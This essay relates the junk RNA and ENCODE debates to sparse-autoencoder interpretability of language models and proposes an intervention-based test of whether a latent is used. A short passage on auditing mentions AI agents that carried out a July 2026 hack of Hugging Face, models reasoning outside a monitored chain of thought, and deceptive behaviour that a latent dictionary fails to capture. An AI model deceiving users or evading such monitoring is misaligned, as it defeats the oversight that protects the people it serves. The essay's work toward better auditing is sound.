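# Functional and Incidental Activity: What the Junk RNA Debate Offers Neural Network Interpretability

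## Transcripts, activations and the question of what is used

Junk RNA is RNA that a cell produces but that has no function maintained by natural selection. Biologists have argued since the 2000s over how much of it human cells contain. Across the body, human cells copy most of the genome into RNA, and nobody has established what most of that RNA does, if anything. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, face a similar problem. Their methods find tens of thousands of patterns inside a trained network. The network's behaviour depends on some of these patterns, but others may have no effect on it.

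### From DNA to a catalogue of transcripts

A genome is an organism's full set of DNA, a long molecule that stores information in the order of four chemical units, or bases. The human genome has about three billion bases. Before a cell can act on a stretch of DNA, it usually has to copy it into RNA, a related but shorter-lived molecule. In this process, called transcription, the enzyme RNA polymerase moves along the DNA and assembles a matching RNA strand, or transcript. *The Human Transcriptome* describes how the cell then splices the transcript by cutting out segments called introns and joining the remaining segments, or exons.

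Some transcripts, the messenger RNAs, are templates for proteins. The exons of protein-coding genes make up less than 3% of the human genome (Hangauer, Vaughn and McManus, *Pervasive Transcription of the Human Genome*, 2013). Other transcripts function as RNA. The first known examples, discovered in the 1950s, were the RNAs of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, and the small RNAs that bring it amino acids (Palazzo and Lee, *Non-coding RNA*, 2015). Biologists call a transcript a long non-coding RNA, or lncRNA, if it is longer than 200 nucleotides (the units of RNA) and does not encode a protein. The label applies whether or not the molecule has a known function.

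Biologists mostly use RNA sequencing to find out which transcripts a tissue contains. *RNA-seq data science* (Deshpande, Chhugani and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. The experimenter extracts the RNA, converts it into DNA, makes many copies of that DNA and breaks it into short fragments. A sequencing machine then determines the order of bases in each fragment. Each of these sequences is called a read, and one run can yield up to 150 million reads. Software looks for each read's best match in a reference genome. A read that matches a stretch of DNA is evidence that the cells transcribed that stretch, and the number of matching reads gives an estimate of how much RNA came from it.

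Lowe, Shirley and colleagues (2017), in *Transcriptomics technologies*, put the sensitivity of RNA sequencing at about one part in a million, against one in a thousand for microarrays, the older technique. The number of reads limits this sensitivity, so more reads can detect rarer transcripts. Hangauer and colleagues pooled 127 datasets from 23 human tissues, with over 4.5 billion reads that each matched a single place in the genome, or roughly one and a half reads for every base. They counted a position as transcribed if even one read covered it, which gave a figure of 78.9% of the genome. Including known genes and other evidence of transcription raised this to 85.2%. Each time they lowered the number of reads they required, more of the genome counted as transcribed, and they expected deeper sequencing to add still more.

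Palazzo and Lee explain much of this by ordinary biochemistry. RNA polymerase starts preferentially at promoters, the stretches of DNA that mark where a gene's transcription begins, but it has a low probability of starting on any DNA it can reach. Across billions of bases and many cells, that low probability would produce a little RNA from almost everywhere, and an assay with a threshold of one read will detect it. This fits their estimates that a typical mammalian cell holds 300,000 to a million molecules of messenger RNA, but only 3,000 to 50,000 molecules of nearly all its lncRNAs combined. Most transcripts from outside the catalogued genes average well under one copy per cell.

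Palazzo and Lee concede that low abundance does not settle whether an RNA is functional, since an RNA that acts where it was made may need only a few copies. Hangauer and colleagues interpreted their data as evidence that the transcripts were not just noise. They found 53,864 candidate lncRNAs at roughly one copy per cell or more, with expression that differed reproducibly between tissues. Only 925 remained when they raised the threshold thirtyfold. The ENCODE consortium, which mapped biochemical activity across the genome, had gone further and assigned functions to 80% of it.

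These measurements feed into catalogues such as GENCODE, the main reference list of human and mouse genes. *GENCODE 2025* (Mudge, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2024) reports that between April 2022 and October 2024 the catalogue's count of human lncRNA genes rose from 19,095 to 35,934, while its count of protein-coding genes rose from 19,370 to 19,433. The jump in lncRNA genes came from a better method, which Kaur, Perteghella and colleagues (2024) describe in *GENCODE*. They used molecular probes to capture RNA from chosen regions, 2.9% of the genome in all, before sequencing it. Of the new human transcripts they assembled, 78.5% appeared only in samples enriched this way. They argue that the genes they added have well-formed promoters and show signs of selection, so genes discovered late may still be functional.

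The current GENCODE release (GENCODE, 2026), published in June 2026, lists 35,885 lncRNA genes and 191,063 transcripts from them. RNAcentral (2025), which merges several databases, lists 65,187 lncRNA genes, so the count depends partly on who compiles it. Very few entries have a known role. In December 2014, Palazzo and Lee found 166 human lncRNAs in a database of biologically validated ones. That number is old, but ten years later Mudge and colleagues still described the function of most annotated transcripts as obscure.

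### From weights to a dictionary of latents

A neural network takes an input, such as a passage of text converted to numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of stored numbers, called weights, and then applies a fixed rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The weights stay the same after training, but the network computes new activations for every input.

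The weights start out random. In a language model, as Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) explains in an interview with the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra, training consists of predicting the next word in a huge body of text over and over, with tiny adjustments along the way. The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent. If $L$ is a measure of the error on a batch of text and $\theta$ is one weight, the update is

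$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Each weight moves a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. In this basic form the rule depends on the error and nothing else, so there is no guarantee that a person can follow the computation that results.

Interpretability researchers therefore look for meaningful units in the activations. Single neurons, each one number in a layer's output, are the obvious candidates, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) works with directions instead. A layer with $n$ neurons produces a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and a feature such as "this text is in French" is a direction in that space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation vector as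 a weighted sum,

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. At most $n$ directions can all be at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and this arrangement is superposition.

Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example with five features in two dimensions, their directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are active, each with strength 1, measuring along the direction of either one gives 1 plus the cosine of 72 degrees, which is 1.31 instead of 1. If the two are not neighbours, the measurement is 0.19. The scheme works tolerably well when features are sparse, meaning that few are present on any one input, because they then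 rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks but thought it unclear how much would carry over to real ones.

If features overlap in this way, nobody can find them by going through the neurons one at a time. The common remedy is to train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. From an activation vector $x$ the SAE computes a much longer list $z$, and from $z$ it rebuilds an approximation of $x$:

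$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}} = \sum_{j} z_j d_j + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ is a function that sets many entries to zero, and each $d_j$, a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, is a direction in the original space. One such dictionary item is a latent. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

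The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ penalises poor reconstruction. The sparsity penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values in $z$, pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few latents. Some newer designs replace the sparsity penalty with a cap on the number of active latents.

Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAE dictionaries 32 times as many latents as the activation vectors have dimensions. That came to 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and 131,072 for one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. They set the SAEs so that between 80 and 320 latents would be active on a typical token (a word or piece of a word).

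Two things about this procedure matter for the comparison with RNA. First, the experimenter fixes the length of the dictionary before training, so 73,728 is a design choice, not an estimate of how many features Gemma has. Second, the loss measures only how accurately the SAE reconstructs $x$ and how sparse $z$ is. It doesn't depend on what later layers do with $x$, so an SAE can reach a low loss partly by describing aspects of the activations that have no effect on the output.

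### Two lists without labels

RNA sequencing and SAEs both produce very long lists of what is present, without indicating which entries matter. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can match a verbal description without the network using it. A feature is used if it contributes to a stated behaviour of the network on stated inputs, and incidental if it is present on those inputs but does not contribute to that behaviour.

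When a model adds up the figures in a French invoice, its activations also carry information about the language, because French words differ from English ones. An SAE may well produce a latent that is active on French text. Removing that latent might not change the total, in which case the latent is incidental to the addition. The same latent may be essential when the model writes a reply in French, so the definition has to name a behaviour and a set of inputs.

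The distinction matters in practice when people audit a model by examining its internals. Levine writes that safety monitoring currently relies on the chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. Investigators of a July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relied on such text from the AI agents that carried it out. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. When they do, an auditor has to look at the activations.

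Suppose the auditor finds a latent labelled "deception" active while a model advises a customer. This could be a serious warning if the model's answer depends on the latent, but the activity may be incidental, perhaps because the customer asked about fraud. The opposite error is harder to notice, because the latent stays inactive and the auditor approves a model whose deceptive behaviour depends on directions that the dictionary never captured. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to a related weakness in probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. A probe can detect information that the activations encode but the network doesn't use.

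The table below compares the cell with the network. Its pairings are provisional inferences from the two literatures, and no published work appears to have made the full comparison.

| In the cell | In the network | What they share | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | Weights | Stored information that outlasts any single use | Genomes evolved; gradient descent set the weights |
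| Transcript | Activation | A temporary product that varies with the tissue or the input | A transcript copies one stretch of DNA; an activation combines many weights with the input |
| Cell machinery that acts on RNA | Downstream layers | The parts through which the product can have an effect | Cells break down much of their stray RNA; networks have no obvious equivalent |
| Catalogue, such as GENCODE | Dictionary of SAE latents | A list of what an instrument detected | The experimenter chooses the length of the dictionary |

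The last row leaves out a further difficulty. A transcript is a molecule whose copies a biologist can count, whereas a latent is an SAE's estimate of how the activations divide into parts. Korznikov and colleagues note that for real networks nobody has the true list of features to check this estimate against. A sceptic can therefore doubt both that the network uses a latent and that the latent corresponds to any real unit of the network. Biologists have a milder version of this problem. Hangauer and colleagues warn that some of their lncRNAs may be fragments of longer ones, and Mudge and colleagues say that many GENCODE entries are still incomplete.

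### Earlier comparisons

Interpretability researchers have borrowed from other sciences before. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its analogy from brain imaging, where a standard analysis once found apparent brain responses in a dead salmon shown emotional scenes.

Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), published in The Gradient, comes closer to the RNA debate. She asks how anyone can know that a model uses the interpretable patterns researchers find in it, and she takes several possible answers from evolutionary biology. A pattern may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but is unused by the end. Or it may be a side effect of training, which she compares to junk DNA. She notes that gradient descent is not literally evolution. She proposes examining checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, as well as the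 finished model.

In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra gives the example of image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class of image, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers intervened in training to prevent these neurons from forming, even though they look like exactly what a classifier needs. The result shows that a network can do without selective neurons if it trains without them, but not whether a network that already has them depends on them. Saphra mentions junk DNA in only one sentence of the essay and does not discuss the criteria biologists use to distinguish junk from functional DNA.

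*Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same biology to make nearly the opposite point. Its name refers to DNA that biologists had dismissed as junk before some of it turned out to have regulatory roles. Engineers often shrink language models by pruning, which means setting the smallest weights to zero, on the assumption that those weights do little. Yin and colleagues pruned several models and tested them on tasks of varying difficulty. Pruning lowered performance more on harder tasks, and further training did not repair the loss on difficult ones. On a multiple-choice exam with five worked examples in the prompt, one model lost about 14% of its weights with no drop in score. The same pruning lowered its score when the prompt had no examples, which made the task harder.

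The experiment tested weights, which belong in the genome row of the table, and its result does not carry over to activations. Every weight in a network could matter for some task even if many directions in its activations had no effect on the output. But the experiment is still relevant to how activations should be tested, because someone who had tried only the easy version of the exam would have concluded that 14% of the model was dispensable.

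## What "function" means in a genome and in a network

Biologists use "function" to mean either the effect that explains why a part exists or what the part contributes to something the whole system does. Doolittle (2018), in *We simply cannot go on being so vague about 'function'*, calls these "why it is there" and "what it does". He allows that both may be legitimate, but objects that people who publicised ENCODE's results used evidence of what DNA does to refute a claim about why it is there. An interpretability researcher who says that a network uses a latent can make a similar mistake, so "used" needs a careful definition too.

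### Two theories of function

The selected-effect theory defines a part's function by why the part is there. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed an early version in 1973, in which a part's function is the effect it has that also explains its presence. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) explicitly defines function in terms of history. Roughly, an item has F as its function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did. Pumping blood is a function of human hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped to spread the genes that build hearts. Karen Neander defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

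Two odd cases show how much function depends on history. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function. If scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump but have no function, because it was not copied from anything. Millikan accepts this result and compares the double's heart to fool's gold.

The causal-role theory comes from Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*. Let $s$ be a system that is able to do $\psi$, and let $A$ be an explanation of how it does so. A component $x$ has the function of doing $\phi$ in $s$, relative to $A$, if

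1. $x$ is able to do $\phi$ in $s$, and
2. $A$ adequately explains how $s$ can do $\psi$, in part by citing the ability of $x$ to do $\phi$.

For the heart, $\phi$ is pumping and $\psi$ is carrying food, oxygen and wastes around the body. The definition doesn't refer to the past, so the accidental double's heart has a function and the diseased heart no longer does. The system also doesn't have to be alive. Millikan points out that, on this definition, clouds arguably have the function of making rain within the water cycle.

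The second theory is easier to apply to a neural network because an experimenter can find out what a part contributes without first deciding whether training is a kind of selection. It might be on Garson's broad view in *How to be a function pluralist*, which includes trial-and-error learning. But causal roles provide no obvious standard of malfunction. Garson reports Neander's argument that even physiologists need one, because bodies vary so much that physiologists have to describe a body whose parts all work normally, and that selection history is a good way to define "normally". If a latent stops contributing on some unusual input, the causal-role theory lets us say that it has no role there, but not that it is broken.

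### The heart, the jumping gene and the spacer

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but it isn't why we have hearts, so only pumping is a selected-effect function. Cummins reaches the same conclusion with more difficulty. The circulatory system can make a throbbing noise at various tempos, and the heart's beating explains the throb, so the beating technically meets his definition. He replies that such an analysis has little explanatory interest. An analysis is worth more when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity they explain and different in kind, and when the parts have to work together in a complex way. Explaining a rhythmic noise by a rhythmic beat does poorly on all of these. Cummins admits that this makes function a matter of degree, and he allows that heart sounds could have a function in an account of some psychological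 capacity that depended on them.

Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, raise a different problem. In *On causal roles and selected effects*, Doolittle and Brunet (2017) estimate that this self-copying accounts for about half of the human genome. An element that copies itself well leaves more copies, so selection among elements favours copying. Copying therefore has a selected-effect function for the element, but not for the person who carries it. Doolittle and Brunet write that these elements have functions "for themselves, not for us". Causal roles also depend on the system under study. In *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*, Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo (2020) give the example of an element that raises the genome's mutation rate, which has that causal role even if the extra mutations harm the organism.

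Some DNA serves only as a spacer. Palazzo and Lee note that introns need a minimum length for efficient splicing, whatever their sequence. Such a spacer can have a function under both theories, because selection maintains its presence and its length contributes to splicing. Doolittle asks whether RNA accidentally transcribed from spacer DNA is functional too. It may not be, even if the sequence looks conserved because of the DNA's function. He also describes a case where the act of transcription affects a nearby gene but the RNA it produces is irrelevant. In both cases "this region is functional" is too vague, because the function belongs to the DNA or to the act of transcription, not to the transcript.

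### Why critics find causal roles too cheap

*Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology* (Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues, 2014) argues that everything in a genome has effects but only some things have functions. It proposes reserving "function" for selected effects and using "role", "activity" or "effect" for the rest. Some effects matter a great deal without being functions, such as the diseases that certain repeated DNA sequences cause. Others, which the paper calls mere effects, have no significant biological consequence. One example is the temperature at which the two strands of DNA separate.

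Doolittle and colleagues object to causal-role definitions of function because an investigator can define the system and its capacities so broadly that anything qualifies. Every nucleotide in the genome serves as a template for its own replication, so if the capacity under study were "getting copied", the whole genome would have a role in it. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015), in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, borrow the example of a car hitting a pedestrian. Under this loose usage, the car's hood would have the function of harming the pedestrian, and the pedestrian would have the function of denting the hood. Philosophers who favour causal roles had trusted biologists to choose sensible capacities. Doolittle and colleagues think ENCODE's 80% figure showed this trust was misplaced.

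One remedy is to name the capacity before looking for parts that contribute to it, since an investigator who chooses the capacity afterwards can always find one that fits. The same precaution makes sense for networks. A latent that is active on French text contributes at least to the network's capacity to have the text's language detected by a probe. That contribution is trivial, like the heart's contribution to circulatory noise, and it doesn't show whether the latent affects the network's output.

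Palazzo and Lee reply that a causal role can be enough to show function "as long as the appropriate causal role is chosen". For an RNA, the right experiment is to eliminate it and see whether this harms development or some other process that the organism's fitness depends on. They are stricter about other experiments, such as forcing cells to make too much of an RNA. If those cells turn cancerous, the RNA may only be soaking up a protein that would otherwise kill them, which a random RNA might also do. If the RNA instead catalysed a reaction that damaged DNA, the evidence of function would be much stronger, because nobody would expect a random sequence to do that.

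This reply seems right, but causal roles still depend partly on selection, because Palazzo and Lee identify the appropriate capacities by how they affect fitness. This standard also makes some functions undetectable in practice. They point out that an RNA whose loss reduced the number of offspring by 0.1% would matter in the wild, but a laboratory experiment would probably miss the effect. Networks have no equally settled standard for choosing the capacity, so the experimenter has to choose a behaviour and say which one it is.

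### Graur's classes and their network counterparts

Linquist and colleagues divide selected effects into two kinds. A part has an origin function if selection shaped it for that effect, as it shaped hearts to pump. It has a maintenance function if selection now removes mutations that damage the effect, however the effect arose. In some strains of the mould *Neurospora*, one intron can cut itself out of its RNA without help. In other strains, an unrelated protein happened to bind that intron and stabilise it. Mutations that would have disabled the intron then became harmless, and some spread by chance, so the intron can no longer cut itself out without the protein. Selection now preserves the protein's binding, though it did not favour the binding when it first arose.

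Authors differ on whether such a case counts as functional. Doolittle and Brunet ask three questions about a piece of DNA: whether it has any detectable effect beyond its mere presence, whether that effect currently contributes to fitness, and whether past selection for that contribution explains why the DNA is there. They call DNA "functional", in the selected-effect sense, only if all three answers are yes, so they would not count the protein's help with splicing. Graur and colleagues would count it, because they also accept DNA that selection only maintains. According to Doolittle and Brunet, ENCODE addressed only the first question.

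Graur and colleagues then sort DNA by what selection acts on. In literal DNA the order of the bases matters, meaning that only a very small subset of the $4^n$ possible sequences of $n$ bases could do the same job. For instance, only three of the 64 possible three-base sequences specify the amino acid isoleucine. In indifferent DNA, such as a spacer, selection acts on whether the DNA is present but not on its sequence. Junk DNA neither helps nor harms the organism. Garbage DNA harms it and persists only because selection is slow and imperfect. To separate junk from indifferent DNA, they cite an experiment that deleted about 2.4 million bases from the mouse genome. The mice showed no detectable difference in growth, reproduction or lifespan, so Graur and colleagues classify the deleted DNA as junk. A cell may transcribe any of these kinds of DNA, which is how it comes to contain junk RNA.

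The table below lists a proposed network counterpart for each class. The pairings are inferred from Graur's definitions, not from experiments on networks.

| DNA class | What selection acts on | Network counterpart | Expected result of an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | The order of the bases | Use that depends on content | Behaviour changes if the activation takes the value it has on a different input |
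| Indifferent | The presence of the DNA | Use that does not depend on content | Behaviour fails if the activation is set to zero, but survives if it is fixed at its average |
| Junk | Nothing | Inert activity | Behaviour survives all of these changes |
| Garbage | The presence of the DNA, which selection opposes | Harmful interference | Behaviour improves if the activation is set to zero |

The indifferent row is the least familiar. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes

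$$y = \max(0,\; a + c - 2)$$

where $a$ varies between 0 and 1 with the input, and $c$ equals 2 on every input. The output is then simply $a$. If an experimenter sets $c$ to zero, the sum never rises above zero and the output is always 0. If the experimenter fixes $c$ at its average, which is 2, nothing changes. So the network depends on $c$, although $c$ carries no information about the input.

Interference between overlapping directions can be harmful, but the feature that distorts one computation may be essential to another. Graur, by contrast, classifies a stretch of DNA by its total effect on the organism's fitness, so a given stretch is either junk or not. The nearest equivalent to fitness in a network would be its total error on the training data, but an auditor usually cares about a narrower behaviour, such as lying to customers, which may barely affect that total. The network classes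 therefore describe a part's relation to one behaviour, and the same part can belong to different classes for different behaviours.

### Carrying information and playing a role

Philosophers who study language models have drawn a similar distinction in asking when an internal state represents something. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) complains that machine-learning researchers apply "representation" to almost anything that lies causally between input and output. Yetman proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a state $R$ to represent a feature $z$: $R$ carries information about $z$; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to $z$, which survives small changes in circumstances; and $R$ plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

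Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

$H(R)$ is the uncertainty about $R$, and $H(R \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $z$ is known. The condition only requires that $I(R,z)$ be greater than zero, which is easy to satisfy. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. Someone who navigates by the map relies on the information about the streets, not the ink. Yetman also imagines using the map to mop up spilled milk. The map is then doing something, but what is printed on it makes no difference. The same is true of the sequence of spacer DNA and the value of the constant $c$ above.

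*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) finds the same division across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. It separates four aspects of an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether the information is in a format that later stages could process, and whether those stages actually use it. A rat looking for food in a maze may carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, which doesn't help it find the food but could become useful if it wanted to climb out. Information can also be useful but badly formatted. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further to make the object's identity explicit.

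A state can hold useful information in a convenient format without affecting behaviour. A successful probe is therefore evidence that information is present in an accessible format, and perhaps useful for the task, but not that later stages use it. Baker and colleagues don't regard the weaker notions of representation as mistakes, since a researcher comparing how two networks encode images may not need a stronger one.

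### A working definition of "used"

All this suggests a stricter version of the earlier definition of a used feature. The proposal is an inference from the biology and philosophy above. Let $b(x)$ measure how strongly a behaviour $B$ appears when the network receives input $x$, and let $b_{I(P)}(x)$ be the same measurement after an intervention $I$ on a part $P$. The average loss of the behaviour over a set of inputs $D$ is

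$$\Delta(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,b(x) - b_{I(P)}(x)\,\right]$$

The network uses $P$ for $B$ on $D$, as tested by $I$, if $\Delta(P)$ is clearly larger than the loss in a stated comparison, such as the same intervention on a random direction. If $P$ is active on $D$ but $\Delta(P)$ is no larger than the comparison loss, $P$ counts as incidental. A clearly negative $\Delta(P)$ indicates that $P$ interferes with $B$. These definitions apply whether or not the behaviour is desirable, so a latent that makes a model lie counts as used for lying.

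The earlier invoice example can be extended with invented figures. The model comments on each French invoice it receives, and it replies in French 98% of the time. That falls to 40% when the experimenter sets the French latent to zero at every token, but only to 97% when the experimenter instead removes a random direction of the same size. By the definition, the model uses the latent to reply in French. The next table changes one item at a time.

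| Item changed | New choice | Result | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | The latent at the invoice's heading only | 97% of replies in French | Incidental |
| Behaviour | Adding up the figures correctly | 95% correct with or without the latent | Incidental |
| Inputs | The same invoices plus an instruction to answer in French | 98% of replies in French | Incidental |
| Intervention | Fix the latent at its average on French invoices | 98% of replies in French | Incidental |
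| Comparison | Set other, equally active latents to zero | 41% of replies in French | No more used than the others |

The latent may still contribute at the heading despite the result there, because the rest of the invoice is also in French and gives the model other evidence of the language. Cummins used kidneys to make this point against an earlier theory, which held that a part's function had to be necessary for the system's activity. A healthy person can lose the left kidney and still clear waste from the blood, even though clearing waste is that kidney's function. The working definition is open to the same objection, because it measures how far a behaviour depends on a part, and a part with a backup can contribute without being needed. An experimenter who suspects a backup should test the two together, or remove the backup first and then see whether the original part matters.

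The inputs matter too, because an explicit instruction in them makes the latent unnecessary. Averaging over inputs can also hide a contribution. If a latent helps on half of the invoices and does equal harm on the rest, $\Delta(P)$ is zero.

Changing the intervention resembles switching from deleting a spacer to scrambling its sequence. On French invoices the latent barely varies, so replacing it with its average has no effect, and its use looks independent of content. If half of the invoices were in English, the average would fall between the French and English values, and the model might well reply in the wrong language. Whether a use depends on content therefore varies with the inputs, and an experimenter who reports only "we replaced the latent with its average" leaves out what those inputs were.

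Palazzo and Lee ask how often a random RNA would bind to protein complexes, and the choice of comparison here raises a similar question. A random direction is a weak comparison if the model hardly responds to random directions, and the other active latents are a stricter one. If removing any of them does as much damage, the result shows that the model is fragile and gives no reason to think this latent has a special connection with French.

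Yetman would probably object that such a definition is too narrow. Yetman argues that an earlier proposal by Harding, which also ties representation to a particular task, loses explanatory power. A person with a map of Toronto can use it for any route in the city, and an account limited to one route would miss that. This is a fair criticism of the definition as a theory of representation. But the narrow version is safer for reporting experiments, because researchers can still build up a claim about French in general by testing letters, conversations and legal documents as well as invoices.

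## Why activity alone does not show function

Recording which transcripts in a cell or latents in a network are active takes far less time than deleting every one individually, so activity would be a useful shortcut if it reliably indicated function. The ENCODE consortium treated activity as a sign of function in 2012, when it assigned biochemical functions to 80% of the human genome. Several of the objections to its claim also apply to neural networks.

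### ENCODE's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. DNA that biologists already know to be functional has recognisable biochemical signatures. Cells transcribe genes, for example, and proteins bind to the DNA that regulates them.
2. ENCODE's assays found at least one such signature on 80.4% of the genome.
3. A stretch of DNA with such a signature is functional.

It follows that 80.4% of the genome is functional. The consortium based the second premise on 1,640 sets of measurements covering 147 cell types. Its categories overlap, so their shares add up to more than the total.

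| What the assays detected | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| RNA copied from the DNA | 62% |
| Chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around | 56.1% |
| Open DNA, which an enzyme can easily cut | 15.2% |
| Regions where regulatory proteins bind | 8.1% |
| Motifs and footprints that mark the exact bases a protein touches | 8.5% |
| At least one signature of any kind | 80.4% |

A base counted towards the total if any assay detected a signature there in any cell type. This rule can turn rare events into wide coverage. Suppose that every base had a 1% chance of an incidental signal in each cell type, independently of the others. The chance of at least one signal across 147 cell types would be

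$$1 - 0.99^{147} \approx 0.77$$

The calculation shows why a total like ENCODE's 80.4% can grow as researchers add cell types, even if the added signals do nothing. It does not estimate how much of the 80.4% was incidental, because real signals are not independent, ENCODE did not run every assay on every cell type, and it checked that signals recurred in repeat measurements.

Birney (2012), who led the project's analysis, wrote in *ENCODE my own thoughts* that the 80% total should not surprise anyone. Known genes, introns included, already covered 60% of the genome, and several assays mark everything a cell transcribes. Counting only exons and the exact sites of protein binding gave 9%. Birney thought ENCODE had found at most half of such sites, which raised the estimate to about 20%. He had wanted to publicise both the 80% and the 20%, but the consortium chose the larger figure, partly because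 it included every experiment and partly because it suggested a genome "alive with activity". Eddy (2013) called the resulting publicity misleading in *The ENCODE project*.

If the third premise is a definition of "functional", the argument is valid but shows only that 80.4% of the genome is biochemically active. Birney defends the figure in roughly this sense, as a measure of "specific biochemical activity". If the premise is instead a claim about what the DNA does for the organism, it needs separate evidence. Scientific American's *Friction over Function* reports that John Stamatoyannopoulos, one of ENCODE's senior scientists, accepted that the definition has nothing to do with why a region might matter. He still thought that so much activity suggested far more regulatory DNA than biologists had believed.

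ENCODE has since become more careful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The ENCODE Project and the ENCODE Controversy*, leading members of the project did not repeat the 80.4% figure when they replied to their critics in 2014. A later ENCODE paper, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, counts a biochemical activity as a sign of function only if it has a "mechanistic" role in regulating genes or the genome.

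### Signatures that junk can share

Doolittle and Brunet's first objection is that inferring function from these signatures is a logical mistake, known as affirming the consequent. The fact that functional DNA has these signatures does not imply that all DNA with them is functional. Surgeons wear gloves at work, but so do hospital cleaners, so counting everyone in gloves as a surgeon would greatly overestimate the number of surgeons.

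Activity can still be evidence of function, but how strong it is depends on how common activity is. Let $F$ mean that a stretch of DNA is functional and $A$ that it is active. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A)} \le \frac{P(F)}{0.8}$$

because $P(A \mid F)$ cannot exceed 1 and $P(A)$ is about 0.8. Learning that a stretch is active can therefore multiply the probability that it is functional by at most 1.25. Doolittle and Brunet cite estimates that perhaps 90% of human DNA makes no contribution to fitness that depends on its sequence. Someone who starts from 10% on that basis should move to 12.5% at most. A signature found on only 8.5% of the genome could in principle raise the probability almost twelvefold, so ENCODE's narrow categories may be much better evidence than its headline total.

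Some of the activity also has an obvious explanation other than usefulness. Sandwalk's *Sean Eddy on junk DNA and ENCODE* (2012) quotes Eddy's point that sequences derived from transposable elements should be active by ENCODE's definitions. Many of them sit inside genes, so the cell transcribes them along with the gene. Transposable elements also need transcription to spread. Cells suppress them by binding proteins to the DNA and modifying nearby histones, and ENCODE's assays detect these changes as activity.

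Even Birney accepts that a signal can appear reliably in the same type of cell without mattering. He dislikes the phrase "biological noise" because it suggests random variation, and he prefers "biologically neutral" for events that are entirely reproducible but that natural selection does not act on. Reproducibility is even weaker evidence of function in a neural network. Apart from small rounding differences, a trained network computes the same activations every time it receives the same input, whether or not anything later in the network depends on them.

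The argument lacks a baseline, a measurement of how much activity DNA without a function would produce. *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (The Finch and Pea, 2013) makes this criticism and describes a test of 1,300 random DNA sequences intended to provide that baseline.

### Genomes much larger than ours

A second line of criticism is older than ENCODE. The C-value is the amount of DNA in one set of an organism's chromosomes. Eddy (2012) explains in *The C-value paradox, junk DNA and ENCODE* that C-values vary more than 100,000-fold among eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, and correlate poorly with how complex the organisms seem. Some single-celled amoebae have genomes up to 100 times the size of ours. C.A. Thomas Jr named this mismatch the C-value paradox in 1971.

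Doolittle and Brunet note that a lungfish can have 36 times as much DNA as a human, while the Japanese pufferfish has one-eighth as much as a human and roughly the same number of protein-coding genes. They suggest that the lungfish may be that much more complicated, that most of its DNA may be unnecessary, or that its genome may spread the same functions over far more DNA. They ask why anyone should be confident that humans need all their DNA if a fish could manage with one thirty-sixth of what the lungfish has.

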